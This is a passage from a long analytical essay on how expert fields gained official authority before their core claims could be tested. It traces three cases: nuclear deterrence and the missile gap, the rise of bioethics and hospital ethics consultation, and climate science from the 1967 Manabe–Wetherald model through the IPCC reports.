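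| Source of forecast | Soviet ICBMs predicted |
|---|---|
| Air Force intelligence, late 1957 | 500 in 1960 |
| CIA, early 1960 | 36 by the end of 1960 and 100 by mid-1961 |
| National estimate before September 1961 | 140–200 in mid-1961 |
| National estimate of September 1961 | 10–25 at the time |

The Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960, so the CIA's forecast was 18 times too high and the Air Force's 250 times. Even the revised figure of 10 to 25 was too high. The United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap.

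The CIA's forecast in early 1960 assumed an "orderly" rate of production, but even that proved much too fast. The revised estimate, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), concluded that the Soviets had probably chosen to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles while they developed a smaller one. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a 1968 draft, conceded that the agency's estimates had contributed to the crisis but denied that they had caused it. The intelligence agencies were not solely responsible. Air Force officers also had an interest in a large Soviet force, because it would justify a large American one.

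RAND's analysts had not invented the gap, and their 1956 report had called matching the Soviets plane for plane irrelevant to deterrence. But they had warned that Soviet missiles could soon destroy the bombers on the ground, and two missiles were too few to do that. They were prepared for the opposite mistake, underestimating the Soviets. The same report noted that past intelligence had understated Soviet progress in nuclear weapons, so the team considered itself cautious when it used estimates lower than the official ones.

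The error lasted about four years. The CIA (1975) attributed the dispute to a gap in information, which spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed in late 1961. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, credits a satellite mission that year with the definitive proof that Siberia was not full of missiles. The core claims of nuclear strategy never got a correction of this kind, because they depend on why Soviet leaders didn't use their missiles, which a satellite can't show.

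### The critics and the replies

The political theorist Philip Green argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that deterrence theorists had passed off political judgements as science. In their calculations, they assumed that the Soviet Union was an aggressive enemy and that leaders on both sides would act rationally, although these were the claims that most needed an argument. Green's objection is stronger against theories of when threats work than against the base study. The Air Force had to put its bombers somewhere, and even a commander who doubted that the Soviets would attack could see a reason to keep the bombers out of their easy reach.

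In *Blind Oracles* (2006), a history of intellectuals and American foreign policy, Kuklick argued instead that many brilliant thinkers played a minor role and at best provided a rationale for policies that governments had adopted for political reasons. The base study is a partial counterexample. Wohlstetter's team persuaded the Air Force to change its plan after Congress had already voted $3.5 billion for bases under it, but the Air Force then picked the solution that its generals liked. McNamara's retreat from targeting enemy forces fits Kuklick's view better, since the budget seems to have mattered at least as much as the theory.

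Secrecy made such criticism harder to answer. The Air Force classified the base study as top secret, and the cover of the 1956 report prohibited quoting or summarising it without permission. Outsiders like Green and Blackett, whose agreement could have helped settle the core claims, could not read much of the evidence. Of the 264 reports on attacking and defending air bases that RAND produced between 1951 and 2020, only 95 are now unclassified.

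Some defenders of deterrence have replied that it needs no elaborate proof. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, quoted in a letter in Inference, said that deterrence is not a theory at all, and that only "a little common sense" is required to see the folly of provoking nuclear retaliation. He may be right, but if common sense is enough, governments have little need for experts to identify the conditions under which deterrence works. Wohlstetter, by contrast, had argued that deterrence was difficult and easily lost.

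In a letter responding to Waltz, a critic argued that deterrence is a theory and that its predictions have often failed. Waltz and others had developed the idea of a "nuclear revolution". According to *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), the idea is that nuclear weapons make victory between nuclear powers impossible, so those powers should feel more secure, stop racing for arms and care less about allies and territory. But the United States sought nuclear superiority during the late Cold War. Mahnken, in *Book Review Roundtable*, describes a gap between the theories of the period and its practice.

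Supporters of the theory can say that it describes what nuclear weapons make possible, not what governments believe. In 1969 President Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert to frighten Moscow into pressuring North Vietnam. Arms Control Association's *The Revolution That Failed* argues that the alert had no effect on Soviet leaders, which is what the theory would predict. This defense is fair, but it gives up the theory's forecasts of how states will behave, which were the part that outsiders could check.

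### What statistics and the long peace can establish

With no nuclear war to study, later researchers looked for evidence in crises. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons do little to help a state compel others to change their behaviour. Matthew Kroenig, who studied crises between nuclear powers, found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. These researchers asked somewhat different questions, and there have been so few crises of this kind that a handful of disputed cases can affect the result.

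Crisis data also leave out the cases where deterrence works best. If a threat is so convincing that nobody challenges it, no crisis occurs. Governments also choose which threats to make, and may save nuclear ones for cases where ordinary pressure has already failed. A low success rate would then reflect the difficulty of the cases more than the weakness of the weapons. Compelling an opponent to give up what it already has is probably also harder than deterring it from taking something new, so Sechser and Fuhrmann's result does not refute deterrence.

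Wilson (2008) went further, calling the field "mostly conjectural" and arguing that what little clear evidence exists counts against deterrence, because the threat of destroying cities tends to stiffen resistance. Culp replied in the same journal with *A Critical Examination of "The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence"*, part of a three-part debate. Wilson's argument about resistance seems to apply mainly to countries already at war. Even if a people would fight on after losing a city, the prospect of that loss might still deter their leaders from starting a war.

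The most popular evidence for deterrence is that no nuclear war has happened since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. If the annual risk of war were a constant *p*, the chance of 77 years without one would be (1 − *p*)⁷⁷.

| Risk of nuclear war per year | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 68% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 2% |

The long peace is therefore good evidence against a risk of 5 per cent a year, but poor evidence against 1 per cent. Even a 1 per cent annual risk would make a nuclear war more likely than not within a lifetime. Someone previously undecided between 0.1 and 1 per cent should now favour the lower figure by only about two to one. The real risk has surely varied, and was presumably much higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in most other years. The record is also biased, because a large enough war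 would have left few survivors to estimate the risk.

Even a very low risk of war would not show that nuclear deterrence was the cause. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War and general satisfaction with the postwar order would have kept the great powers at peace without nuclear weapons. Others give more credit to luck. Fear of retaliation could also have been decisive in some crises and irrelevant in others. To tell these explanations apart, historians would need to find leaders who wanted to attack but held back because they feared retaliation from the other side's surviving weapons. Government archives may contain some cases, but leaders seldom record the wars they decided not to start, and they are even less likely to record how many surviving bombers it took to dissuade them.

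## Bioethics: authority over questions that evidence alone cannot settle

Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, is harder to test than a theory of nuclear deterrence, for which a war would at least provide some evidence. Its core claim is that doctors, patients and families make better decisions on these questions with guidance from people trained in ethics. Researchers can test part of this claim by checking whether an ethicist's advice shortens a dispute or gets the law right. But no experiment can show whether it was right to stop a dying patient's treatment, because people who agree on every fact of the case may still disagree.

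*Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* (Aulisio, 2016) begins with a case from Seattle. Around 1960, Belding Scribner developed a permanent shunt that let doctors connect a patient to a dialysis machine repeatedly. His centre had 17 places, and far more people needed one. Medical tests could show who needed dialysis but not who should get it, so Scribner asked a surgeon and a group of lay people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, to set the criteria. They considered each candidate's income, marital status and future potential, among other things. When the press reported this in 1962, critics accused the "God Committee" of judging patients' social worth.

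### The institutes and the national commission

The philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, in 1969. Callahan (2012), in *The Hastings Center and the early years of bioethics*, attributed its founding to public scrutiny of medicine, worry about new technology, and his own wish to put his philosophical training to practical use. The founders expected a staff of four or five at most. By the end of the 1970s the center had a staff of 15 and a budget of nearly $1 million, much of it from foundations.

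The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened at Georgetown University in 1971 with a $1.35 million grant, according to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. *Bioethics Centers*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that the Hastings Center avoided ties to a university for fear of losing its mix of disciplines, while the Kennedy Institute set up professorships and a degree programme. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser estimates that funding for the whole field through the 1970s was roughly $10 million to $20 million, and says the funders "got lucky" in how much it achieved.

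Many doctors did not want such help. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on a proposed national commission on medical ethics. Christiaan Barnard, who had just performed the first human heart transplant, called the idea an insult to American doctors. His teacher Owen Wangensteen could not see what theologians, lawyers or philosophers would add, because "the fellow who holds the apple can peel it best". Surgeons knew more about transplants than philosophers did, but their expertise could not settle who should get scarce treatment, which had been the problem in Seattle.

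In 1972 the New York Times exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had followed Black men with untreated syphilis for 40 years, deceiving them and withholding effective treatment. Two years later Congress created a national commission to identify the ethical principles for research on human subjects. Only two of its eleven members were professors of ethics, and most of the others were doctors, scientists or lawyers. Tuskegee was strong evidence that researchers needed outside supervision, but it was not evidence that ethicists would be good at supervising them.

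The commission set out three principles in *The Belmont Report* (1979) and tied each to a practical requirement. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits, and justice requires them to select subjects fairly. The commission conceded that these principles could not always resolve particular problems "beyond dispute".

### How ethics entered medical schools and hospitals

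None of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, and fifteen taught nothing on the subject. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools required a course. Their teachers needed a textbook, but hardly anyone had written one because there had been no market. Tom Beauchamp of the Kennedy Institute, the Belmont Report's main author, had been writing a textbook with his colleague James Childress while he worked on the report. Their *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* came out in 1979, and a generation of doctors learned to discuss ethics in its terms. The book may well have deserved its success, but it also had the large advantage of being available when schools needed it.

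Hospitals turned to ethics committees after the case of Karen Quinlan, a 21-year-old woman who fell into a vegetative state in 1975. Her parents asked the hospital to remove her respirator. The doctors refused because they, like the American Medical Association, considered it killing. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court sided with the parents and suggested that ethics committees might advise in such cases instead of the courts. The judges mainly had in mind groups of doctors who would confirm the prognosis.

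In 1983 a presidential commission endorsed ethics committees and published a model bill for setting them up. Associations of paediatricians and hospitals also backed them, as an alternative to government investigations when parents and doctors withheld treatment from disabled newborns. The AMA, which had opposed the committees, began supporting them in 1985.

The sources disagree about how fast hospital ethics committees spread. The historian Robert Baker, quoted by Open Philanthropy, cites a 1983 survey of more than 400 hospitals with over 200 beds, in which 4.3 per cent had a committee. He says the share reached 60 per cent by 1985. Aulisio cites the same survey but gives a figure of 1 per cent, presumably an estimate for hospitals of all sizes, and says the share reached 60 per cent in the late 1980s. By the late 1990s more than 90 per cent of hospitals had a committee. The body that accredits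 hospitals began requiring some mechanism for handling ethical issues in 1988, according to Baker, or in 1992, according to Aulisio.

Judges wanted fewer of these cases, and hospitals wanted to keep investigators out. A committee could serve both purposes even if its moral advice was mediocre. Baker reports that the committees eased the distress of staff who had been making such decisions without any procedure. That is a real benefit, but it does not show that their decisions improved.

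### Why American doctors lost jurisdiction

Baker attributes the rise of bioethics in America to the American Medical Association (AMA). Historians often credit new technology and research scandals, but Baker objects that Europe had the same technology, so technology cannot explain why the field began in America. From 1903 until the 1970s, the AMA left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles by his own conscience and gave up making authoritative statements about what they required. When courts and officials needed answers, organised medicine had none, so they turned to outsiders. Baker compares this to Prohibition, which took alcohol off the market and left a gap for cola makers.

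In Europe, he argues, the profession never left such a gap. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities, and bioethicists had no part in the major decisions. But doctors can keep jurisdiction over a moral question without answering it well. Britain's National Health Service faced the same shortage of dialysis as Seattle and covertly limited treatment to younger patients. This avoided a public row, but an age limit hidden from patients is hardly better than the Seattle criteria.

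The European comparison supports Baker, but it can't isolate the AMA's role because America also had rich foundations and courts willing to hear cases like Quinlan's. *Strategic Ambiguity* (Schütz 2023), a study of Callahan's writings, adds the American attachment to individual rights as another difference. Barnard's American colleagues also didn't talk like people who had abandoned medical ethics, though Baker could fairly reply that they were claiming an authority their profession had not exercised for decades.

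European hospitals have since acquired ethics services too. In *Utilization and Evaluation of Ethics Consultation Services in Neonatal Intensive Care*, Göbert, von Blanckenburg and colleagues (2024) surveyed the heads of German neonatal intensive care units. Fewer than four in ten replied, and 90 per cent of those had a service available. In Italy more than two thirds of ethics committees may give consultations, but most received very few requests in 2016, according to *Clinical ethics consultation among Italian ethics committee*. This fits Baker's view that European doctors kept control, but American doctors do not ask for much advice either. Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, found that the median service handled three cases a year. American bioethicists gained influence over textbooks and commissions, but doctors in both Europe and America still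 seem to settle most cases without them.

### The four principles

The first scholars to take up bioethics were mostly theologians. Secular philosophers joined in large numbers in the mid-1970s and did their own boundary work. Callahan recalled a constant struggle to get them to tolerate theologians at meetings, because they found theological argument vague and sectarian. Nobody had shown that theologians gave worse advice, but a national commission had to address citizens of every faith and none, and secular principles suited that purpose.

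Beauchamp and Childress proposed four:

- **Respect for autonomy:** let competent people make their own decisions.
- **Nonmaleficence:** do not harm them.
- **Beneficence:** act for their good.
- **Justice:** distribute benefits and burdens fairly.

A Catholic and an atheist can accept all four principles, which is much of their appeal. In 1990 the philosophers Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected that the principles are a checklist of considerations, with no method for resolving conflicts between them. Suppose a man will die unless surgeons amputate his infected leg, and he refuses. Autonomy favours leaving him alone and beneficence favours operating, so two ethicists who accept every principle can give opposite advice. A single principle can also support opposite conclusions. The national commission described a dilemma over whether respect for prisoners means letting them volunteer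 for experiments or protecting them from pressure to volunteer.

Beauchamp and Childress replied that each principle is binding unless a weightier one overrides it in a particular case. Ethicists can make a principle more specific, for example by ruling that surgeons must never operate on a competent adult who understands the consequences and refuses. They can also balance principles if they give reasons, have no better alternative and infringe the overridden principle as little as possible. On this view, a fixed ranking would be worse, because if autonomy always came first, a patient who could no longer benefit from the last intensive-care bed could keep it while somebody else died for lack of it.

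They seem to be right about fixed rankings. But they concede in their reply that hard cases depend mostly on the judgement of the person applying the principles, and the principles don't show that a trained ethicist has better judgement than an experienced nurse. The principles are still useful as a checklist, which might have led the Seattle committee to ask whether it was just to consider a patient's income.

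Callahan came to dislike the four-principles approach for a different reason. In a 1973 essay, he had said that bioethicists should help doctors make the right decisions, and that this urgently required some commonly shared principles. The Library of Congress cited the essay when it created a catalogue category for bioethics in 1974. According to Schütz, Callahan later called the approach "the main reductionist agent" in the field and complained that it crowded out larger questions, such as what medicine is for.

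### Trials of ethics consultation

The best-known test of ethicists at work is a randomised trial that Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published in 2003. *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* (Nanavaty, 2003) describes how nurses in seven American intensive-care units identified 551 patients whose treatment was causing conflict involving staff or relatives, or soon would. Many of the disputes were about whether to continue aggressive treatment or only keep the patient comfortable. The researchers randomly assigned 278 patients to an offer of ethics consultation and 273 to usual care. The consultant explained the ethical issues to those involved, discussed the patient's wishes and prospects, and tried to help them agree.

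| Outcome | Consultation offered | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 173 (63%) | 156 (57.8%) |
| *Among those who died:* | | |
| Days in hospital | 8.66 | 11.62 |
| Days in intensive care | 6.42 | 7.86 |
| Days on a ventilator | 6.52 | 8.22 |
| Days of artificial food and fluids | 7.36 | 8.38 (not significant) |

Of the doctors, nurses, patients and relatives interviewed, 87 per cent found the consultations helpful. Death rates differed by about five percentage points. This could easily be chance, but as Nanavaty points out, the trial may have been too small to detect a real difference. A rough calculation from the figures gives a plausible range from 3 points fewer deaths with consultation to 13 points more. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which funded the trial, therefore went too far in saying that the similar death rates allayed fears that consultation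 was a pretext for "pulling the plug".

Only 211 of the patients in the consultation group received a consultation, and 77 in the other group also received one. Such crossover usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. The comparison of patients who died is harder to interpret, because consultation could have affected who died as well as how long they stayed.

Later evidence on length of stay is consistent with this. The East Asian trial in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation* had only 62 patients, but it too found shorter stays and no difference in survival. *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, a review of earlier reviews, reports pooled results in which intensive care stays were 1.2 days shorter, again with no effect on mortality.

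Whether a shorter stay is better is a moral question. Schneiderman's team called treatment "nonbeneficial" if the patient died before leaving hospital, because it had failed to achieve a fundamental goal of medicine. Many families would agree, but others would value three more days, perhaps because a son was flying home or because their religion forbids giving up. Even a higher death rate would not show that the consultants were wrong, since some patients may not have wanted the treatment that kept them alive. Nor would shorter stays show that the consultants had moral expertise, since a hospital could probably also shorten stays by having an accountant put pressure on relatives.

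The trial also did not show that ethics training was what helped. *Ethics Consults*, a commentary on consultation in intensive care, describes the consultants as facilitators and mediators, none of whom "told everyone what was right". Researchers would have to compare ethicists with equally skilled mediators who lack ethics training to find out whether the training adds anything. Dr Brody, an ethics committee member, told American Medical News (2008) that testing consultants "assumes you have a yardstick of what counts as a successful resolution", and that committees claim no such certainty. Yet in the survey by Fox and colleagues, consultation services recommended a single best course of action in 46 per cent of cases.

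### Who gives the advice, and whether to certify them

Fox and colleagues surveyed a random sample of American hospitals in 2017 and 2018, and 77 per cent responded. They estimated that ethics consultants handled 68,000 cases a year, nearly twice as many as in 2000. On average, only 8 per cent of consultants had a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, and 41 per cent had learned the work without direct supervision. Nearly half were doctors or nurses, and fewer than 3 per cent were philosophers. The critic Tom Koch has accused bioethics of making the "medically untrained, philosophical adept" the judge of clinical choices, which may describe the textbooks but does not describe most of these consultants.

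The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities responded to worries about quality with standards, a code of ethics and, most recently, a certification programme for consultants. The case for certification is that a badly run consultation can harm patients, and that a consultant who does not know the law on refusing treatment shouldn't advise a family about it. An examination can test that kind of knowledge.

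Critics fear that a certificate will suggest that ethics consultants have moral authority. The lawyer Giles Scofield has long argued that consultants cannot claim special authority over right and wrong in a democracy, where citizens' moral views are supposed to count equally. Defenders answer that the certificate covers knowledge and skill in running a discussion, not moral wisdom. This is fair, but a frightened family may not notice the distinction, just as jurors did not know what forensic examiners had been tested on to earn their certificates. A written exam is also a poor test of whether a consultant can calm a quarrel at a bedside.

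Certification would mean more if the society checked it against results. Researchers could ask healthy people what treatment they would want in various emergencies, then have certified and uncertified consultants talk to the relatives and see whether the certified ones predict the answers better. They could also give the same case to several consultants and count how often the recommendations conflict. Both tests would show how much the advice a family gets depends on which consultant is on duty, though neither would settle what is right. Hospitals seem to be losing interest in even simpler checks. The share with a formal process for evaluating their ethics service fell from 28 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent in the later survey.

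## Climate science: official standing first, confirmation later

The core claim of climate science is that human emissions of greenhouse gases are warming the planet by a predictable amount. These gases, chiefly carbon dioxide, absorb heat that the ground gives off and send some of it back down. Unlike a hospital ethicist's advice, this claim can be tested with thermometers, but the test takes decades. Governments gave the field official standing before the results were in by setting up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. In 1990, the panel reported that the warming up to then might be largely natural.

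### The 1967 model and the Charney range

Physicists established in the mid-nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, but a century later they still could not say how much warming a given amount would cause. In 1963 Fritz Möller found that the answer depended heavily on a model's assumptions, and wrote that the theory "becomes very questionable". Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, of a US government laboratory in Princeton, answered him in 1967. They recognised that rising air, which carries heat away from the ground, affects the surface temperature as well as radiation does, as Mitchell explains in *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*.

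Manabe and Wetherald modelled a single column of air and assumed that its relative humidity stays constant, so warmer air holds more water vapour, which is also a greenhouse gas. In the model, doubling carbon dioxide warmed the surface by about 2°C. The model also predicted that carbon dioxide would warm the troposphere, roughly the lowest 15 km of the atmosphere, and cool the stratosphere above it. Nobody could check this in 1967 because there were no long temperature records from that high up.

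In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust such results. The academy convened nine scientists, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, for five days in July. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, began with a calculation simple enough to do by hand. The eventual warming is Δ*Q*/λ, where Δ*Q* is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 4 watts per square metre, and λ is the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree it warms.

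- If only the temperature changes, λ is about 4 and the warming is 1°C.
- Extra water vapour traps more heat, which halves λ to 2 and doubles the warming to 2°C.
- Melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. This lowers λ to about 1.7 and raises the warming to 2.4°C, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4.5°C.

The group based its official range mainly on five runs of three-dimensional models, three from Manabe's team and two from James Hansen's at NASA. Only one of the five had appeared in print. The group found another in an unpublished manuscript and a third in a research proposal, and heard about the other two privately. It then reasoned as follows:

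1. Manabe's runs gave 2 to 3°C. They probably understated some of the feedbacks that amplify warming, so 2°C could serve as a lower bound.
2. Hansen's runs gave 3.5 and 3.9°C and probably overstated those feedbacks. The group took 3.5°C, from the more realistic run, as an upper bound.
3. It had found no strong feedback that would reduce the warming, so it subtracted only 0.5°C at the bottom. High clouds were more uncertain, so it added 1°C at the top.

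Charney and his colleagues estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, with 3°C most likely. They described the bounds from the models as "at best informed guesses". Their stronger evidence was that they had looked for an overlooked effect that would make the warming negligible and found none. They also warned that the oceans might delay the warming by decades, so waiting for clear signs could leave it too late to prevent.

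According to the University of Illinois (2020), the range stayed essentially the same through five IPCC reports, until a team of 25 scientists narrowed it in 2020. The new range was 2.3 to 4.5°C, which raised the lower end but kept the upper end that Charney's group had guessed forty years earlier. The team put the chance of a figure below 2°C at less than 5 per cent.

### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC to tell governments what scientists knew about climate change. Scientists assess the published literature for the panel, which does no research of its own. Other experts and governments comment on the drafts. Governments then "accept" the long chapters as a whole but "approve" the short summary for policymakers line by line. Because the panel works by consensus, a single delegation can delay a sentence.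 The International AI Safety Report borrows from this model.

Since 2001 the panel has also defined its terms for probability numerically. "Likely" means a chance of at least about two in three, "very likely" at least 90 per cent and "extremely likely" at least 95 per cent. Authors separately grade their confidence by how much evidence they have and how well it agrees. Readers can therefore tell a firm finding from a tentative one, which jurors could not do when fingerprint examiners called their method infallible.

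The panel's first report came out in 1990, and the British government paid for its core team (IPCC 1990, foreword). The IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* forecast that, without controls on emissions, the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade (range 0.2 to 0.5°C). It estimated the warming over the previous century at 0.3 to 0.6°C. This fitted the models, but it was also about the size of natural variations, so it "could be largely due to this natural variability". The panel did not expect unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect for a decade or more.

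Governments had thus given the field an official role while its own experts said that the decisive evidence was missing. The role required the experts to report what was known, and did not depend on the field's core claim being true. Governments had given them the means to investigate, but not yet the power to impose measures based on their findings.

| IPCC report | Finding on the cause of recent warming |
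|---|---|
| 1990 | Could be largely natural |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of it |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases very likely caused most of it |
| 2013 | Humans were extremely likely the dominant cause |
| 2021 | Human influence is unequivocal |

In 2017, a US government assessment reached the 2013 wording independently of the panel's plenary meetings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evolving Assessments of Human and Natural Contributions to Climate Change*.

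### The dispute over "discernible human influence"

In November 1995, delegates from about 95 countries met in Madrid to approve the second report's summary. Trenberth's *Some impressions of the IPCC Working Group I 1995 Final (Fifth) Plenary* describes sessions that ran until 8:30 p.m., with translation into six languages. According to an account on the Society of Environmental Journalists' website, a Saudi petroleum ministry official was the most vocal opponent of the sentence about human influence. The delegates eventually accepted the sentence, in a paragraph made up mostly of caveats.

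After the meeting, Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the underlying chapter, revised his text. The Global Climate Coalition, an energy industry lobby group, compared the versions and accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing". Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that he had never seen a more disturbing corruption of peer review. Santer replied, according to Physics Today, that he had only responded to comments, as the rules required, and that Seitz had never contacted him. In an email, Santer (1996) added that he had fought to keep the sections on uncertainty when others wanted to cut them. The *BAMS Open Letter* complained that the Wall Street Journal had printed less than half of a letter from the IPCC's leaders and had left out the names of Santer's 40 supporters.

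Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, found that the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes to a chapter after governments had accepted it. No government had backed Seitz's complaint, and the panel's leaders had authorised the changes. Schneider had signed Santer's letter, so he was not neutral, but that makes his admission of a flaw in the rules more credible. The journal *Nature* also thought the accusations generally false, though it noted that the edits might have subtly favoured the report's conclusions. Seitz and the coalition seem to have found a gap in the procedures but no fraud.

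Other critics raised better objections, which were about the evidence. According to *Revisiting the IPCC's "Discernible Human Influence" Finding* (2020), they pointed out that there were few studies of the pattern of warming, that these focused on the surface, and that nobody had measured natural variability well. Researchers could answer these objections only with more data.

### How scientists identified the cause

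Climate scientists divide the problem into detection and attribution. Detection means showing that a change is too large to be natural variability. Attribution means comparing the observed pattern of change with the pattern each possible cause would produce. Average surface temperature is a poor guide to the cause, because a brighter sun would raise it too. Temperatures at different heights are much more informative.

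| Cause | Troposphere | Stratosphere |
|---|---|---|
| More carbon dioxide | Warms | Cools, and more so higher up |
| Brighter sun | Warms | Warms |
| Large volcanic eruption | Cools for a few years | Warms for a year or two |
| Internal variability, such as El Niño | Varies by region | Varies by region |

Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere because the thin air there loses heat mainly by radiating it to space, and extra carbon dioxide makes it radiate more. Weather balloons and satellites eventually found the pattern that Manabe and Wetherald had predicted. Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues (2023), in *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature*, extended the comparison to a height of about 50 km. They used the average pattern from nine climate models as the human "fingerprint" and measured how closely the satellite data had come to resemble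 it. They also compared the fingerprint with patterns in model runs without human emissions, eruptions or solar changes, to see how often a match arises by chance.

Between 25 and 50 km up, the air cooled by 1 to 2°C from 1986 to 2022, more than ten times what natural variability produces in the models over that long. Including these heights made the fingerprint five times easier to distinguish from natural variability. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo provided a check by briefly warming the stratosphere and cooling the air below, the reverse of the long-term trend. The sun's 11-year cycle also appears in the satellite data, but changes surface temperatures by only about 0.1°C, compared with a twentieth-century warming of about 0.7°C, according to *Comment on "Strong signature of the active Sun"*.

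This method relies on models to estimate natural variability. If their estimate is too low, a match is weaker evidence than it looks. The models also exaggerated both the cooling of the stratosphere and the warming below it over these years. But to explain the observed pattern, natural variability would have to be many times larger than the models estimate, and would also have to cool the whole upper stratosphere while warming the air beneath it. Ozone loss, also caused by humans, accounts for part of the cooling, though it matters less at these heights than lower down.

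### Testing 17 old projections

The fingerprint shows that humans are warming the planet, but the core claim is also that the amount of warming is predictable. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* by comparing 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with what happened afterward. They searched the literature for every early paper that gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels, which made it harder to pick only the successes.

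A projection can fail because the modeller got the physics wrong or misjudged future emissions. To separate the two, the team also compared warming per unit of "forcing", the change in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it emits. Suppose a model projected 1°C of warming from 2 watts per square metre of forcing, but only 1.5 watts occurred and the world warmed by 0.75°C. The model's projection was too high, but its physics was right.

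| Measure | Consistent with observations | Too much warming | Too little warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming per unit of forcing | 14 | 2 | 1 |

Hansen's 1988 projections are the most famous, because he presented them to Congress. The scenario he considered most plausible overstated later warming by about 54 per cent. Forcing grew 27 per cent faster in that scenario than in reality, which explains much of the error. After a rough correction for this difference, the model still appears about 20 per cent too sensitive, but this is within the margin of uncertainty.

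"Consistent" is a fairly lenient standard, since it means only that the difference could be zero given the uncertainties. Several of the 1970s models also benefited from errors that cancelled out. They left out the oceans' delay, which made them warm too fast, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which had the opposite effect. Gavin Schmidt, who co-wrote the evaluation, worked at the NASA institute that had produced Hansen's projections. Still, the projections did much better on average than a forecast of no change, which would have seemed reasonable in the early 1970s, when people thought the world had been cooling for decades. One of the projections that missed, from 1971, was partly Schneider's work and projected too little warming.

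The definition of "settled" used for the other cases also requires informed outside critics to accept the evidence. The physicist Richard Muller doubted the existing temperature records and assembled a team to build a new one, Berkeley Earth, partly funded by a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch. In 2012 Muller announced that the warming was real and that humans were almost entirely the cause. Some critics remain unpersuaded, but Muller changed his mind after testing the doubts he had stated.

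### Caution, political pressure and the glacier error

Some scientists think the IPCC is too cautious. In 2007 it projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, but this range excluded any acceleration in ice-sheet flow because the published literature gave no basis for an estimate. Readers who missed the qualification could easily mistake 59 cm for the worst case. The criticism does not apply to global temperature, where Hausfather and colleagues found that the models had not systematically overestimated or underestimated warming. A consensus body will probably always be slow to report a danger that only a few researchers have studied, and this delay matters most for unlikely catastrophes.

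Governments can also weaken a summary for political reasons. In 2014 they removed several charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary of the volume on reducing emissions. The charts stayed in the full report because governments do not edit the chapters. But line-by-line approval also makes a summary harder to dismiss. Once Saudi Arabia has agreed to a sentence about human influence, no other government can plausibly call it the work of environmentalists.

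The panel's most embarrassing mistake got past all these safeguards. Its 2007 volume on the effects of climate change gave a very high chance that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035. The authors had taken the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which relied on a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors did not properly follow up, which showed that open review achieves little if authors can ignore the reviewers. The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010, and an outside review by the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, led it to adopt a procedure for correcting errors and a policy on conflicts of interest. The false date was in a regional chapter, not the summary, and had no bearing on what was causing the warming.

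### What came from physics and what from the panel

The evidence for the core claim came almost entirely from physics and measurement. Manabe and Wetherald made their prediction 21 years before the IPCC existed, and weather balloons and American satellites supplied most of the data that confirmed it. Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century* that, if scientists had always had today's instruments, they could have detected human influence in 1885 from the cooling of the stratosphere, assuming that the models are realistic. If that is roughly right, the long wait for confirmation was due more to missing instruments than to a lack of official recognition.

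The IPCC helped to organise the research. Since the mid-1990s, modelling groups have done much of their work in conjunction with its reports, which makes their results easier to compare. The reports also put dated forecasts on record, including one from 1990 that was among the 17 Hausfather and colleagues later tested. The panel's larger contribution was to persuade governments. In July 1996 an American official, Tim Wirth, quoted the second report at length when he announced that the United States would support binding limits on emissions. Edwards and Schneider caution that nobody can know how much the report influenced that decision.

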